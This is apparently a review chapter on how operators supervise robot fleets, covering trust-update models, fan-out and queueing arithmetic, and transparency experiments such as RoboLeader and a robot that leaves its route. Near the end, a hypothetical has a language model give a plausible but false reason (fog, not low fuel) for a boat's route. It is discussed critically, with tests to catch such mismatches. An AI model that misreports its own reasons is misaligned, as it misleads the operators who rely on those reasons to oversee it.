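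The flags still help. Without them, the operator would pick her 50 contacts at random, replacing answers that are right 90% of the time with her own, which are right 80% of the time, and the total would fall to 895. A display that ranks the flagged contacts by certainty could also recover some of the lost benefit. If the robot is right on only 10 of its 50 least certain contacts and on 65 of the other 100 flagged ones, the operator can take the 50 least certain and reach 825 + 40 + 65 = 930.

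The example assumes that the operator is as accurate on flagged contacts as on others. This may well be false, since a small, distant boat in heavy spray is hard for people to identify too. If she gets only half of the flagged contacts right, taking them over gains nothing. The flags also don't help with the 25 wrong answers among the 850 unflagged contacts. Checking all 850 would lead to more errors, because she would get only 680 right.

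### A model that updates trust

Lee and See's account does not predict how far the officer's trust will fall after boat four makes a mistake. Computational models try to do this with numbers. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, calculate trust again at each time step with a rule of this form:

new trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + C

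Recent performance is the machine's latest success rate minus a benchmark based on its record so far, so it is negative when the machine does worse than its supervisor has come to expect. A determines how much existing trust carries over, B determines how strongly performance changes trust, and C is a constant. The model has one set of values for good spells and another for bad ones, so it can represent a person who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly, which a model with a single set cannot do.

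Williams and colleagues fitted the model to 51 unpaid volunteers who supervised a simulated team of robots searching a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. While also doing subtraction problems, the volunteers could widen the robots' formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. They reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they did. Williams and colleagues estimated the values from each person's first full session and tested the predictions on the second.

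They sorted the volunteers into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", with trust that persisted about equally in good and bad spells, 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. Separate models for the groups had smaller worst-case errors than one model for everyone. For the pessimists and optimists, the group models even did better than models fitted to each individual, probably because the individual models fitted quirks of the first session that did not recur in the second.

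The model is attractive in practice because a control station could use it to estimate an operator's trust without constantly asking about it. But the percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic group seems to consist of four volunteers. The pessimists' fitted B is also odd because it is negative, which means that a larger shortfall in performance would, on its own, slightly raise their trust. Something other than the rate of finding survivors may have driven their answers. Williams and colleagues plan to have the robots adjust their behaviour to guide the supervisor towards an appropriate level of trust. That would require a much better estimate of trust than this study provides, and a way for the robots to determine what level is appropriate.

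### The fan-out formula

Early models of how many robots one person can supervise were based on the operator's time. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time and ask how much of the user's attention it demands. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use the related idea of neglect tolerance to work out how much time a robot leaves its operator for managing others. This calculation also needs interaction time, which Cummings and Mitchell (2008) define in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* as the time a person needs to restore a robot's performance after it has dropped too low.

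Suppose that a robot works acceptably for 300 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. When she finishes with it, she has 300 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can deal with ten other robots for 30 seconds each, and then she returns to the one she started with. She can therefore supervise 11 robots:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11

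Adding up the robots' shares of attention gives the same result. Each robot takes 30 seconds out of every 330, or one eleventh of the operator's time, so eleven robots take all of it.

The "+ 1" is the robot the operator is dealing with at the moment. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, count robots that are actively making progress, so their count depends on whether a robot keeps working during an interaction. A car nearly always moves while its driver steers it and has almost no neglect time, so the formula gives one car per driver. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for days or months. If each of the 11 robots in the example stops working while the operator attends to it, she still supervises 11, but only ten are working at any moment.

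A short delay can greatly reduce the number of robots one operator can supervise. If she must wait 30 seconds at the start of each interaction, for instance while a video link connects, each interaction takes 60 seconds and the fan-out falls to 300 ÷ 60 + 1 = 6. This applies only if she cannot help another robot while the video loads. If she can, the waiting robot still loses time, but the delay does not reduce the number she can supervise.

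### How the assumptions fail

With 11 robots, the operator is busy every second of the watch, so she can't write a report or answer a call from her commander. If one robot needs two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the other ten each wait an extra 90 seconds. A realistic plan would have to give her fewer than 11 robots to leave some of her time free.

Cummings and Mitchell describe the formula as an upper bound for vehicles that are alike and work independently. Mixed fleets need a separate calculation, in which the fractions of the operator's time that each robot needs must add up to no more than one. If a navy adds a prototype that works for 60 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, the prototype takes half of the operator's time and leaves room for only five of the ordinary robots. Robots that work together are not independent, because a change of course by one may require new instructions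 for three others.

Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots to decide which one needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Checking takes longer with more robots on the display, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. If each robot on the display adds two seconds to an interaction that would otherwise take 30 seconds, one person can supervise seven robots instead of the 11 in the example. Olsen and Wood found that entering commands was a minor part of interaction time when people controlled several robots, so a faster keyboard or joystick would not help much.

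The formula also ignores false alarms and assumes that operators switch between robots in an ideal sequence. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) criticise it for both in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*. If every robot raises one false alarm per cycle and the operator needs 15 seconds to dismiss it, she spends 45 seconds per cycle on each robot, and the fan-out falls from 11 to 7. Making the robots more cautious, so that they call for help more readily, may therefore reduce the number that one person can supervise.

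Researchers can also measure the limit directly by adding robots until the team's results stop improving. Olsen and Wood call this level the fan-out plateau. They rejected the method as too time-consuming, because they would need many runs for each number of robots and a realistic task can last from 20 minutes to several hours. Instead, they gave people more robots than they could use and counted how many were active on average. This takes less time, but the surplus robots add some mental load. Results can also level off because the task needs no more robots, even if the operator could supervise more. For example, a second robot adds nothing if there is only one target to reach.

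### When requests arrive together

The fan-out formula assumes that requests are evenly spaced, but vehicles in service can request help at the same time. Suppose that forty vehicles each request help twice an hour, and that each request takes one minute. That makes 80 minutes of work an hour, which is too much for one operator. Two operators would be busy two thirds of the time, which seems manageable.

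Even in an ordinary hour, some requests wait because others arrived just before them. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length around an average of one minute, gives an average wait of about 48 seconds if the two operators share all forty vehicles. If each operator has her own twenty, the average wait is two minutes, because one operator may have a queue while the other has nothing to do. Sharing therefore reduces waiting, but an operator who covers all forty vehicles will know less about each than one who has watched the same twenty all night.

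If all forty vehicles request help at once, the two operators need 20 minutes to clear the queue, and the last two vehicles wait 19 minutes for an operator. This assumes that no new requests arrive. If the usual 80 an hour kept coming, the operators would have only 40 minutes an hour between them to spare for the backlog, and clearing it would take a full hour. Clearing forty requests in five minutes would take eight operators, who would be busy for only a sixth of a normal hour and would look like overstaffing to someone seeking savings.

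Vehicles that share software, a communications link or a stretch of water are likely to need help at the same time, because one fault or one bank of fog can affect all of them. At least one robotaxi fleet in service has had a surge of simultaneous requests for help. A NASA experiment simulated the problem on a small scale. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, uses data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones over San Diego. Part of the airspace closed from time to time, which forced the pilot to reroute two or four drones at once.

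Chandarana and colleagues then tried to predict from the pilots' actions whether each would rate the workload above or below the median. Their models were right about 64% to 76% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. The time a pilot took to send the first new route was among the best predictors for every kind of workload they modelled. This time includes turning to the problem and understanding it, so the result fits Olsen and Wood's point that interaction involves much more than entering commands. However, pandemic restrictions meant the pilots had to tell a researcher by video link what to do, which made the times longer than they would be at a real control station. Chandarana and colleagues want future software to detect overload as it develops and suggest handing some vehicles to another operator. That would work well when one operator is briefly overloaded,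 but not when the same event overloads all of them.

### How trust changes neglect time

Neglect time depends on the operator's trust as well as on the robot. Olsen and Wood tried to measure it by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal, and timing how long it ran before it arrived or stopped making progress. The resulting times were much longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots before they reached a dead end, and often gave them short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems.

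*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) adds trust to the formula by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the person estimates it can. The robot's ability sets the maximum fan-out, and the team falls further below that maximum as the gap between ability and estimate grows. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the new model was more accurate.

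Undertrust reduces the number of robots one person can supervise, even when the robots work well. In the earlier example, each robot can work alone for 300 seconds. If the operator believes that only 120 seconds is safe and leaves each robot alone for only that long, her fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 instead of 11. A fleet of 55 robots would then need 11 operators on watch instead of five. Extending the robots' endurance to 600 seconds would not change this unless the operators came to believe in the improvement.

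Overtrust leads her to supervise more robots without getting more work done. If she believes that the robots can work for 600 seconds without attention, the formula appears to allow her 21 of them. But each one works for 300 seconds, stands idle for another 300 and then gets its 30 seconds of attention. On average, ten are working, ten are idle and she is dealing with one. She would get the same amount of work from 11 robots. This example assumes that a neglected robot stops safely. A patrol boat that keeps moving with a faulty position sensor may do damage during those extra five minutes.

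If the boats reliably called for help, the officer could wait for their calls, and her estimate would matter less. But her checks are the only safeguard against errors that a boat does not detect. On average, such an error goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks if it begins at a random moment. Checking each boat every ten minutes instead of every five lets her supervise about twice as many boats, but it raises the average delay before she finds such an error from two and a half minutes to five.

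Staffing can force the same behaviour without any change in trust. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each of 21 boats can check each one at most once every ten and a half minutes, however little she trusts it. She may report deep doubts on a questionnaire and still behave as if she trusted the boats completely. Anyone who infers trust from how rarely operators intervene will overestimate it in the most thinly staffed teams.

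Rare checks also give the officer less evidence to correct her trust with. If the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and she checks 500 of its answers, she should see about 100 errors instead of 50, which is hard to miss. If she checks only ten, she should see about two instead of one, which she can't tell from bad luck. An operator with too many boats may therefore keep an outdated level of trust for a long time, through no fault of her own.

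### A simulation with artificial people

Experiments with large teams are expensive, and one alternative is to simulate the people as well as the robots. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, did this with an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and the researcher observes what happens to the group. Five simulated people and five robots worked on a stream of tasks for 2,000 steps of about a minute each. Each success raised a simulated person's trust, measured from 0 to 100, and each failure lowered it 1.5 times as much. Messages from robots also influenced trust. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times.

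| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% |
| Low initial trust, good robots | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | 50.9% |
| High initial trust, poor robots | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% |
| "Optimal" settings | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | 57.0% |

Trust was lowest in the team with the good robots, which had the best results, and highest in the team with the poor robots, which had the worst. Kalluri takes this as evidence that trust does not always match performance, and that working with unreliable robots can inflate trust. But he set the starting trust levels himself, at 20 for the good robots and 70 for the poor ones. Trust rose by 18 points with the good robots and by only three with the poor ones, so the simulated people did respond to quality, but their trust still did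 not match it by the end of the run.

It is stranger that trust in the poor robots rose at all, since two thirds of the tasks in that scenario failed. Each failure lowered trust 1.5 times as much as a success raised it, so if outcomes alone changed trust, total losses would have been three times as large as total gains. In the simulation, losses were only about half as large as gains. Other rules, probably including the effect of the robots' messages, must have added trust regardless of results. The simulation can't show whether real operators would react this way to messages from a failing robot, because Kalluri had to decide that when he wrote the rules.

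His measure of miscalibration also depends on his choice of what to compare trust with. The published errors are close to the difference between the trust score and the robot's reliability setting, as if a trust score of 70 were the right response to a robot that is 70% reliable. By that measure, the team with good robots is the worst calibrated, with an error of 52 points, compared with 33 for the team with poor robots. Comparing trust with the share of tasks that succeeded instead gives errors of about 26 points for the team with good robots and 40 for the team with poor ones, so the team with good robots is the better calibrated of the two.

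Kalluri checked the model against a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which combined the results of many experiments on trust in robots. For four of eight factors, including reliability and transparency, the simulated correlation with trust fell within the meta-analysis's range of uncertainty. The factors also ranked similarly by strength. However, he had already used the same meta-analysis to set how quickly trust rises and falls, so the agreement is not an independent test. Many sets of rules could produce similar correlations but different predictions of what happens to a particular operator after a particular failure.

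In one part of the work, Kalluri ran the program 2,430 times and found that all four factors he varied had statistically significant effects on trust. Those runs show precisely what the program does, but they contain no information about people beyond what he put into the rules, and more runs would not add any. He also found that robot reliability explained 93% of the variation in task success, which is unsurprising because the program uses reliability to determine a task's chance of success.

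A simulation can still show what follows from an assumption. Kalluri expected trust losses to exceed gains overall because each failure counts for more than a success, but gains exceeded losses in every scenario. Arithmetic explains part of this result. If a robot succeeds nine times in ten, nine gains of one point outweigh one loss of 1.5 points. At these values, losses exceed gains only when more than 40% of outcomes are failures. A person can therefore react more strongly to each failure than to each success and still trust a fairly reliable robot more every week. The simulation can't show whether operators behave this way, and Kalluri says that field trials with real teams would provide the strongest test.

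## Experiments on what robots should tell their operators

An officer supervising six boats has only a few seconds to read most of the messages they send, so designers have to decide in advance what the messages should contain. Many experiments on this choice use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which U.S. Army researchers Chen, Barnes and colleagues developed. An "agent" is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal.

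### The levels of the SAT model

The model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around her, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Each level of the model supports one of these steps. Suppose boat four proposes to follow the unclassified contact from the night watch. These invented messages add one level at a time:

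| Level | What the operator learns | Message from boat four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The boat's goal, current action and plan | "Unclassified contact two miles south. Propose to follow at one mile." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the plan | "Contact is unlit and broadcasts no identity. Radar only: spray is blocking the camera." |
| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | "Camera should identify contact within 10 minutes. 7 in 10 chance of keeping track. Will lose it above 25 knots." |

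With only the Level 1 message, the officer can approve the plan without checking it or investigate for herself. The Level 2 message gives her something to check. For example, if a coastguard bulletin has mentioned a fishing boat with a dead battery, she can connect that boat with an unlit contact that broadcasts no identity. With the Level 3 message, she knows when to look again, so she can leave boat four alone for ten minutes and attend to the others.

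Wording matters most at Level 3. A rise in confidence from 95% to 99% means one error in 100 instead of one in 20, though the change looks small when given as percentages. An officer deciding how often to check a boat may find the error rates easier to use.

The model sorts information by kind but does not specify how much of each kind a person can absorb. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) notes that researchers also disagree about whether transparency is a property of the display or of the operator's understanding. An officer could have all three messages on her screen without understanding any of them. Experimenters therefore vary the display and measure what people do with it.

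### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the most favourable results, from an experiment in which participants used a computer to give orders to several unmanned vehicles of different types. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

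In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's recommendation wrong. Someone who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better, participants had to notice when the outside information conflicted with the plan.

Operators performed better, trusted the agent more and rated it more usable as its transparency increased. Their workload and response time did not rise. This was good news for designers, because earlier experiments had found that transparency improved performance and trust calibration but also increased workload and response time.

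The rise in trust is harder to interpret than the rise in performance. The agent was equally unreliable at every level of transparency, so higher trust alone is not evidence of better calibration. The increase would be appropriate if participants had trusted the agent too little at first, and harmful if they had already trusted it too much. Better decisions are stronger evidence of calibration, because participants could only improve by distinguishing good plans from bad ones.

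*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies of displays based on the SAT model, reports that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty. This may be a good result, because an accurate statement of uncertainty should raise trust in the recommendations the software rates as certain and lower it in the others. Average trust could then stay the same, and a questionnaire at the end of a session records only that average.

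Chen and colleagues conclude that performance improved consistently across their studies as agents became more transparent, and that people saw transparent agents as more trustworthy. Wright, who co-wrote that summary, had also run two experiments with less consistent results.

### Reasons and complacency in a simulated convoy

In the first of these experiments, 60 people with an average age of 21 supervised a convoy of three vehicles: their own crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. After about an hour and a half of training, each guided the convoy through three missions of about half an hour. They also had to spot threats in the vehicles' camera feeds, read messages from their commander and answer questions about the situation. A message arrived about every 30 seconds.

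Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as fog, heavy traffic or an enemy. When the convoy approached one, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant could accept or reject. The commander's messages showed whether the hazard was real or had already cleared. RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over the three missions, six of which were wrong. Participants knew nothing about conditions on the detour except that it was at least as safe as the original route.

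Wright and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group received only the recommendation, the second also received the reason for it, and the third received the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information behind it (for example, one, four or six hours). The researchers counted accepting a wrong recommendation as complacency. The percentages below are calculated from each group's average counts.

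| RoboLeader's message | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 91% | 19% | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 94% | 44% | 61.6 |

When RoboLeader gave no reason for its recommendations, participants accepted wrong ones about half the time. Six of the 20 accepted every wrong recommendation. Giving a reason cut acceptance of wrong recommendations to 19% and hardly affected acceptance of good ones, so it did not simply make people suspicious of everything. The reason probably helped them see which of the commander's messages to compare with the recommendation. If RoboLeader cited fog, for example, they could look for a message about whether it had cleared.

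Adding the age of the information, which was accurate and apparently relevant, led people to make worse decisions and undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous and encouraged people to leave the decision to the software. A four-hour-old report of fog is probably out of date, but a four-hour-old report of an ambush may not be, so people cannot tell from the age alone whether a report still holds.

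Trust was lowest in the group with reasons alone, even though that group showed the best judgement. Wright and colleagues had expected its trust to be the highest, but it was significantly lower than in the group that also saw the information's age. The group with reasons alone also found RoboLeader the least usable. The group that saw the age reported less frustration and time pressure than the others, although these differences did not meet the researchers' strict statistical threshold. A navy that chose its displays by asking crews which they liked might well have rejected the one that best protected them from errors.

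Eleven of the 20 people who received reasons alone still accepted at least one wrong recommendation. They took about six seconds to do so, compared with eight seconds in the group without reasons. Wright and colleagues suggest that the shorter time could indicate less deliberation. Some people may have accepted a recommendation because it came with a reason, without checking whether the reason was still true.

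The second experiment gave participants information about hazards on the detour as well as on the original route. Access to RoboLeader's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people who could compare both routes themselves had less need for the software's explanation. Adding the age of the information again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster. Individual differences, such as in spatial ability and attitude to automation, also mattered more than in the first experiment.

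The second experiment suggests an alternative to giving officers longer explanations when they supervise an unmanned fleet. If an officer's chart already shows wrecks, traffic and weather along both of a boat's possible routes, she can judge its choice directly. This works for routes, which are easy to show on a map, but less well for a classifier whose decision depends on thousands of image features.

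### A robot that leaves the agreed route

RoboLeader asked for approval, which kept participants in the loop. Many future robots will act first and inform the operator afterwards. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation in an experiment with 82 participants, mostly university students. In a virtual military mission, each participant followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. On the way, the participant counted red and blue barrels that might contain bombs.

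A video and a training mission taught all participants the agreed route, which crossed a river by a bridge. In the main mission, the robot turned off this route before the river was in sight. It did so silently for half of the participants. The others heard a synthetic voice say, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." They also heard routine updates along the way, such as "Moving to location: left turn". In SAT terms, the routine updates were Level 1, and the explanation of the detour added Level 2. The word "faster" hinted at an outcome, but the robot did not say how certain that outcome was.

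At the riverbank, half of each group read on the screen that the detour had worked and the team had arrived two minutes early. The rest read that the riverbed had not dried out completely, quicksand blocked the way and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's ability, goodwill and integrity four times during the mission on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings fell after a silent turn but stayed stable when the robot gave its reason, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. After learning the outcome, participants whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Kox and colleagues had expected people to be more forgiving of a robot that had explained itself, but failure reduced trust by the same amount with or without an explanation.

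The explanation clearly prevented a loss of trust, but this does not mean it improved calibration. Everyone who heard an explanation heard the same one, and for half of them it was false because the river had not fully dried up. Just before seeing the outcome, these people trusted the robot about as much as those for whom the explanation was true. They had little way of knowing it was false, since the river was out of sight when the robot turned and they had to stay close to the robot. A message that included the uncertainty, such as "6 in 10 chance that the riverbed is firm enough to cross", might have prepared them for the quicksand.

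Extra information did not increase workload. Workload ratings showed no difference between the talking robot and the silent one, and participants counted barrels equally well with both. But the robot gave only four short spoken messages per mission. A supervisor of six such robots would hear 24, and some would overlap.

The design has other weaknesses. One robot spoke and the other did not, so the voice itself may have affected trust. Kox and colleagues think this unlikely, since the routine updates made no difference in the training mission. The groups, of about 20 people each, were also small enough for chance differences to appear. Participants in the eventual success groups rated the robot's goodwill higher even before it left the route, when nobody knew the outcome.

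Kox and colleagues attribute the lack of any effect in the training mission to the video, which had already told participants what to expect, so commentary on a plan that was going well added nothing. Designers can therefore give part of the explanation before the mission. An officer who has studied the boats' patrol plan at the start of her watch needs messages mainly when a boat departs from it. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) similarly proposes that team members fill in a questionnaire about their trust in the robots before a mission, and then learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail. The paper also predicts that this information will increase confidence in the robot, but briefing people on its likely failures should sometimes lower it.

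### Drone pilots and ship navigators

Experienced operators may use a display differently from students. *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a multi-drone display with ten search-and-rescue professionals in Sweden, including police officers and members of the sea rescue society. Each pilot supervised two simulated searches of about ten minutes. In one, the map included a heatmap of where a missing person was most likely to be, based on how lost people usually behave.

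Ahlskog and colleagues report that the heatmap increased trust and reduced workload, but the evidence for increased trust is weak. They compared answers to 12 statements about trust and found a significant difference for only one, which concerned benevolence. If the heatmap had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant difference. The workload scores were slightly lower on average with the heatmap, but ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

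The heatmap also differed from the explanations in the Army and Dutch experiments because it did not describe the drones' reasoning. The drones swept the area in parallel lines regardless of where the missing person was likely to be. One pilot said he would have preferred to start at the most likely spot. The display therefore gave pilots good reason to disagree with the drones' plan, but did not let them change it.

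The experiment is more informative about overload. The researchers froze the screen at unexpected moments and asked the pilots questions such as which drone had caused an alert, what its battery level was and what would happen next. The pilots answered 54% correctly. Only two of the ten could name the drone that had caused the alert, which was the question linked to the notification icon. They found the system messages too frequent and asked for a log, because warnings disappeared before they could read them. They also wanted to be able to send a drone with a low battery home instead of having to land it at once. The pilots lost track within ten minutes, with only a handful of message types to follow. They were trained pilots but had only a short introduction to the system, so practice would probably improve their scores.

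Remote supervision of ships poses similar problems over much longer periods. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies for *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. Their search covered trust, interface design, safety and regulation, so far from all of the studies were experiments on transparency. They find that unsafe human actions cluster in emergencies and when control passes between the ship and the operator. People on shore supervise even ships in the most autonomous of the four classes defined by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

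The review describes two kinds of shore supervisor who need different information. A backup operator follows the incoming data and decides whether to take over. Another operator stays on standby until the ship's system requests help. The standby operator starts with little idea of what has been happening, so a message describing only the current problem may not be enough. She also needs a brief history of the ship's last few manoeuvres and an estimate of how long she has to act.

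Zhang and colleagues recommend, among other displays, ones that show which collision rule a manoeuvre is based on. An invented example is "Turning right to give way to the vessel crossing from the right. Closest approach half a mile, in nine minutes." A qualified navigator knows the rule and can check on the chart whether it applies, so she does not have to accept the software's explanation on trust.

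Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency, which let the researchers examine whether a display that helps in light traffic also helps in busy traffic. However, a shore operator who understands a manoeuvre from the display may still be too late to stop it.

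Zhang and colleagues also propose a display that would estimate the operator's workload and attention in real time, possibly from brain activity, and adjust what it explains and when. The idea suits a small crew, whose workload can change within seconds, but it could be dangerous if the system overestimates the operator's workload and hides information she needs. The error rate of NASA's workload models for drone pilots suggests that such mistakes would be common.

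### Why the results conflict

Kalluri, summarising earlier research, writes that higher transparency generally improves trust calibration, although too much information can overload people. The experiments support the narrower claim that a reason improves calibration when the operator can check it against something else she knows. This would explain why reasons helped in Wright's first experiment, where the commander's messages showed which hazards were real, and why they helped less in the second, where people could already compare the routes themselves. In Kox's experiment, participants could not check the robot's explanation, and they trusted a false explanation as much as a true one.

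The studies also measured different things. Mercado's participants trusted the agent more as transparency increased, while Wright's trusted it least when they made the best use of it. Kox and colleagues measured how trustworthy people thought the robot was, but gave them no chance to reject its decision. A designer who judges success by higher trust will conclude that explanations work in Kox's experiment and that adding the age of information helps in Wright's. If she judges it by how often people reject bad advice, Wright's experiment supports the opposite conclusion about the age of information, and Kox's provides no evidence.

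According to Kalluri's account of the literature, reliability affects trust more than explanations do. He cites a 2013 experiment in which operators adjusted their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, and a 2017 experiment in which trust changed sharply when reliability was around 70% to 80%. Wright's participants saw 18 recommendations and Mercado's saw 24, so they had roughly enough experience to learn how often the software was right. Explanations give operators a way to tell which particular recommendation is wrong, which they cannot learn from the software's average reliability. The agents in Wright's and Mercado's experiments were less than 70% reliable, and people may treat explanations from a machine that is right 95% of the time quite differently.

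Task load is another difference. In Wright's simulation, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, after which everything stopped until they decided. Reading the reason therefore took no time away from watching for threats, whereas boats at sea keep moving while the operator reads. In the earlier example, one person could supervise 11 robots that each worked alone for 300 seconds and then needed 30 seconds of attention. If reading explanations adds ten seconds to each interaction, that person can supervise only eight (300 ÷ 40 + 1 = 8.5). There is no loss if the explanation also saves the operator ten seconds of working out what is wrong. Mercado's finding that response times did not rise suggests that this can happen.

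### Rare errors and long watches

All of these experiments used one supervisor and a few vehicles, and none lasted nearly as long as a full watch. Wright's sessions were among the longest, at about three and a half hours including training, and three of the 76 people who signed up fell asleep. A real watch officer has more at stake than a student paid 15 dollars an hour, but also works many more quiet nights. Studying how workload grows with larger fleets, or how trust recovers after an error, requires other kinds of experiment.

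Errors in these experiments were also far more frequent than a good machine's would be. A third of RoboLeader's recommendations were wrong, so reading the reasons was useful several times per session. If a boat's software gave one wrong recommendation in 500, an officer who read every explanation would find nothing wrong for weeks, and she might stop reading long before an error appeared. Laboratory studies can hardly test this. Wright's 60 participants made a total of 1,080 decisions in the first experiment, and at one error in 500 they would have encountered only about two wrong recommendations among them.

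Experimenters could partly get round this by adding false recommendations to the displays of working crews, under controlled conditions, and recording how many the crews reject. They could then measure vigilance over months instead of hours. But crews would have to know that such tests occur, which might make them more careful than usual.

### Explanations written by language models

The researchers scripted every message in Kox's experiment, and RoboLeader's messages followed fixed formats for each group. A language model could write explanations as events unfold and answer the operator's questions. Kox and colleagues consider this a promising way for people to have real conversations with robots, and cite a study in which adding such models to robots increased trust. Being able to ask "Why not go north of the sandbank?" would help an officer who suspects a mistake, but a fluent explanation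 can also increase trust when the boat is wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that the explanation may not match the calculation. Suppose the boat's planning software avoids a channel because the boat does not have enough fuel to get through it. If the language model receives only the chosen route and a weather map, it may write that the boat is avoiding fog. This explanation is plausible because there is fog in the channel, but it is wrong. When the fog clears, the officer orders the boat into the channel, and it runs out of fuel.

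This error differs from the one in Kox's experiment, where the robot was wrong about the river but really had changed course because of it. In the fuel example, the explanation is right about the weather but wrong about why the boat made its decision. The officer can catch a false statement about the world by checking her chart or camera, but checking the weather will not reveal that the boat's stated reason is false, and may make her more confident in it.

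Engineers can test for such mismatches by changing one input at a time. If they remove the fog from the weather map and the planner still avoids the channel, fog did not decide the route. If they add fuel and the boat takes the channel, it had been avoiding the channel because fuel was low. They can run thousands of these comparisons in simulation before a boat goes to sea. The test is harder when several factors contribute to a decision, because removing any one of them may change nothing.

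Designers could also restrict what the language model writes. The planner could fill in a fixed sentence with its own values ("Avoiding channel: needs 40 litres more fuel than available"), which is less flexible but comes directly from the calculation. The language model could still answer follow-up questions by rerunning the planner with different inputs and reporting the result. If a language model also chooses the route, there may be no separate calculation to report, and engineers would have to rely on changing the inputs and observing what the boat does.

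## Experiments on how trust changes after errors and across several robots

An officer will probably trust a robot boat less if it gives a false explanation and then runs out of fuel. Researchers have studied how far trust falls after an error, how much of it returns, and whether trust in other machines also falls. Their findings depend partly on how they measure trust.

### Measuring trust

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires, which ask people how far they agree with statements about a machine or how often they expect it to do its job. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt) cites research showing that people define words in these questionnaires differently and find some questions ambiguous. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers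 usually have to pause the experiment or wait for a break to ask their questions. By then, someone who lost trust in a robot during the task may have regained it.

Reliance behaviour is easier to record as it happens, because software can log whether an operator accepts a recommendation unread, checks it first or rejects it unread. But an officer with 21 boats to check may accept advice unread because she lacks time, not because she trusts it, and a bored operator may check advice she already believes.

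Physiological signals such as heart rate, sweating, brain activity and eye movements also change from second to second. Webb and Hunt cite a 2024 study in which people scanned their surroundings more actively after a robot had failed. But the same signal can have several causes. If the officer's heart speeds up as boat four approaches a tanker, she may distrust the boat or simply fear a collision. The sensors are also expensive and can get in the way.

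None of these measures shows by itself whether trust is calibrated. Two officers may both rate their trust in their boats at 80 out of 100, although one officer's boats classify 95% of contacts correctly and the other's only 60%. At least one officer is miscalibrated, but the scores don't show which. Knowing the boats' accuracy isn't enough to tell, because a rating of 80 doesn't mean that the officer expects 80% of the classifications to be correct. Researchers also need to see whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice, as Wright and colleagues did with RoboLeader.

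### Supervising search-and-rescue drones

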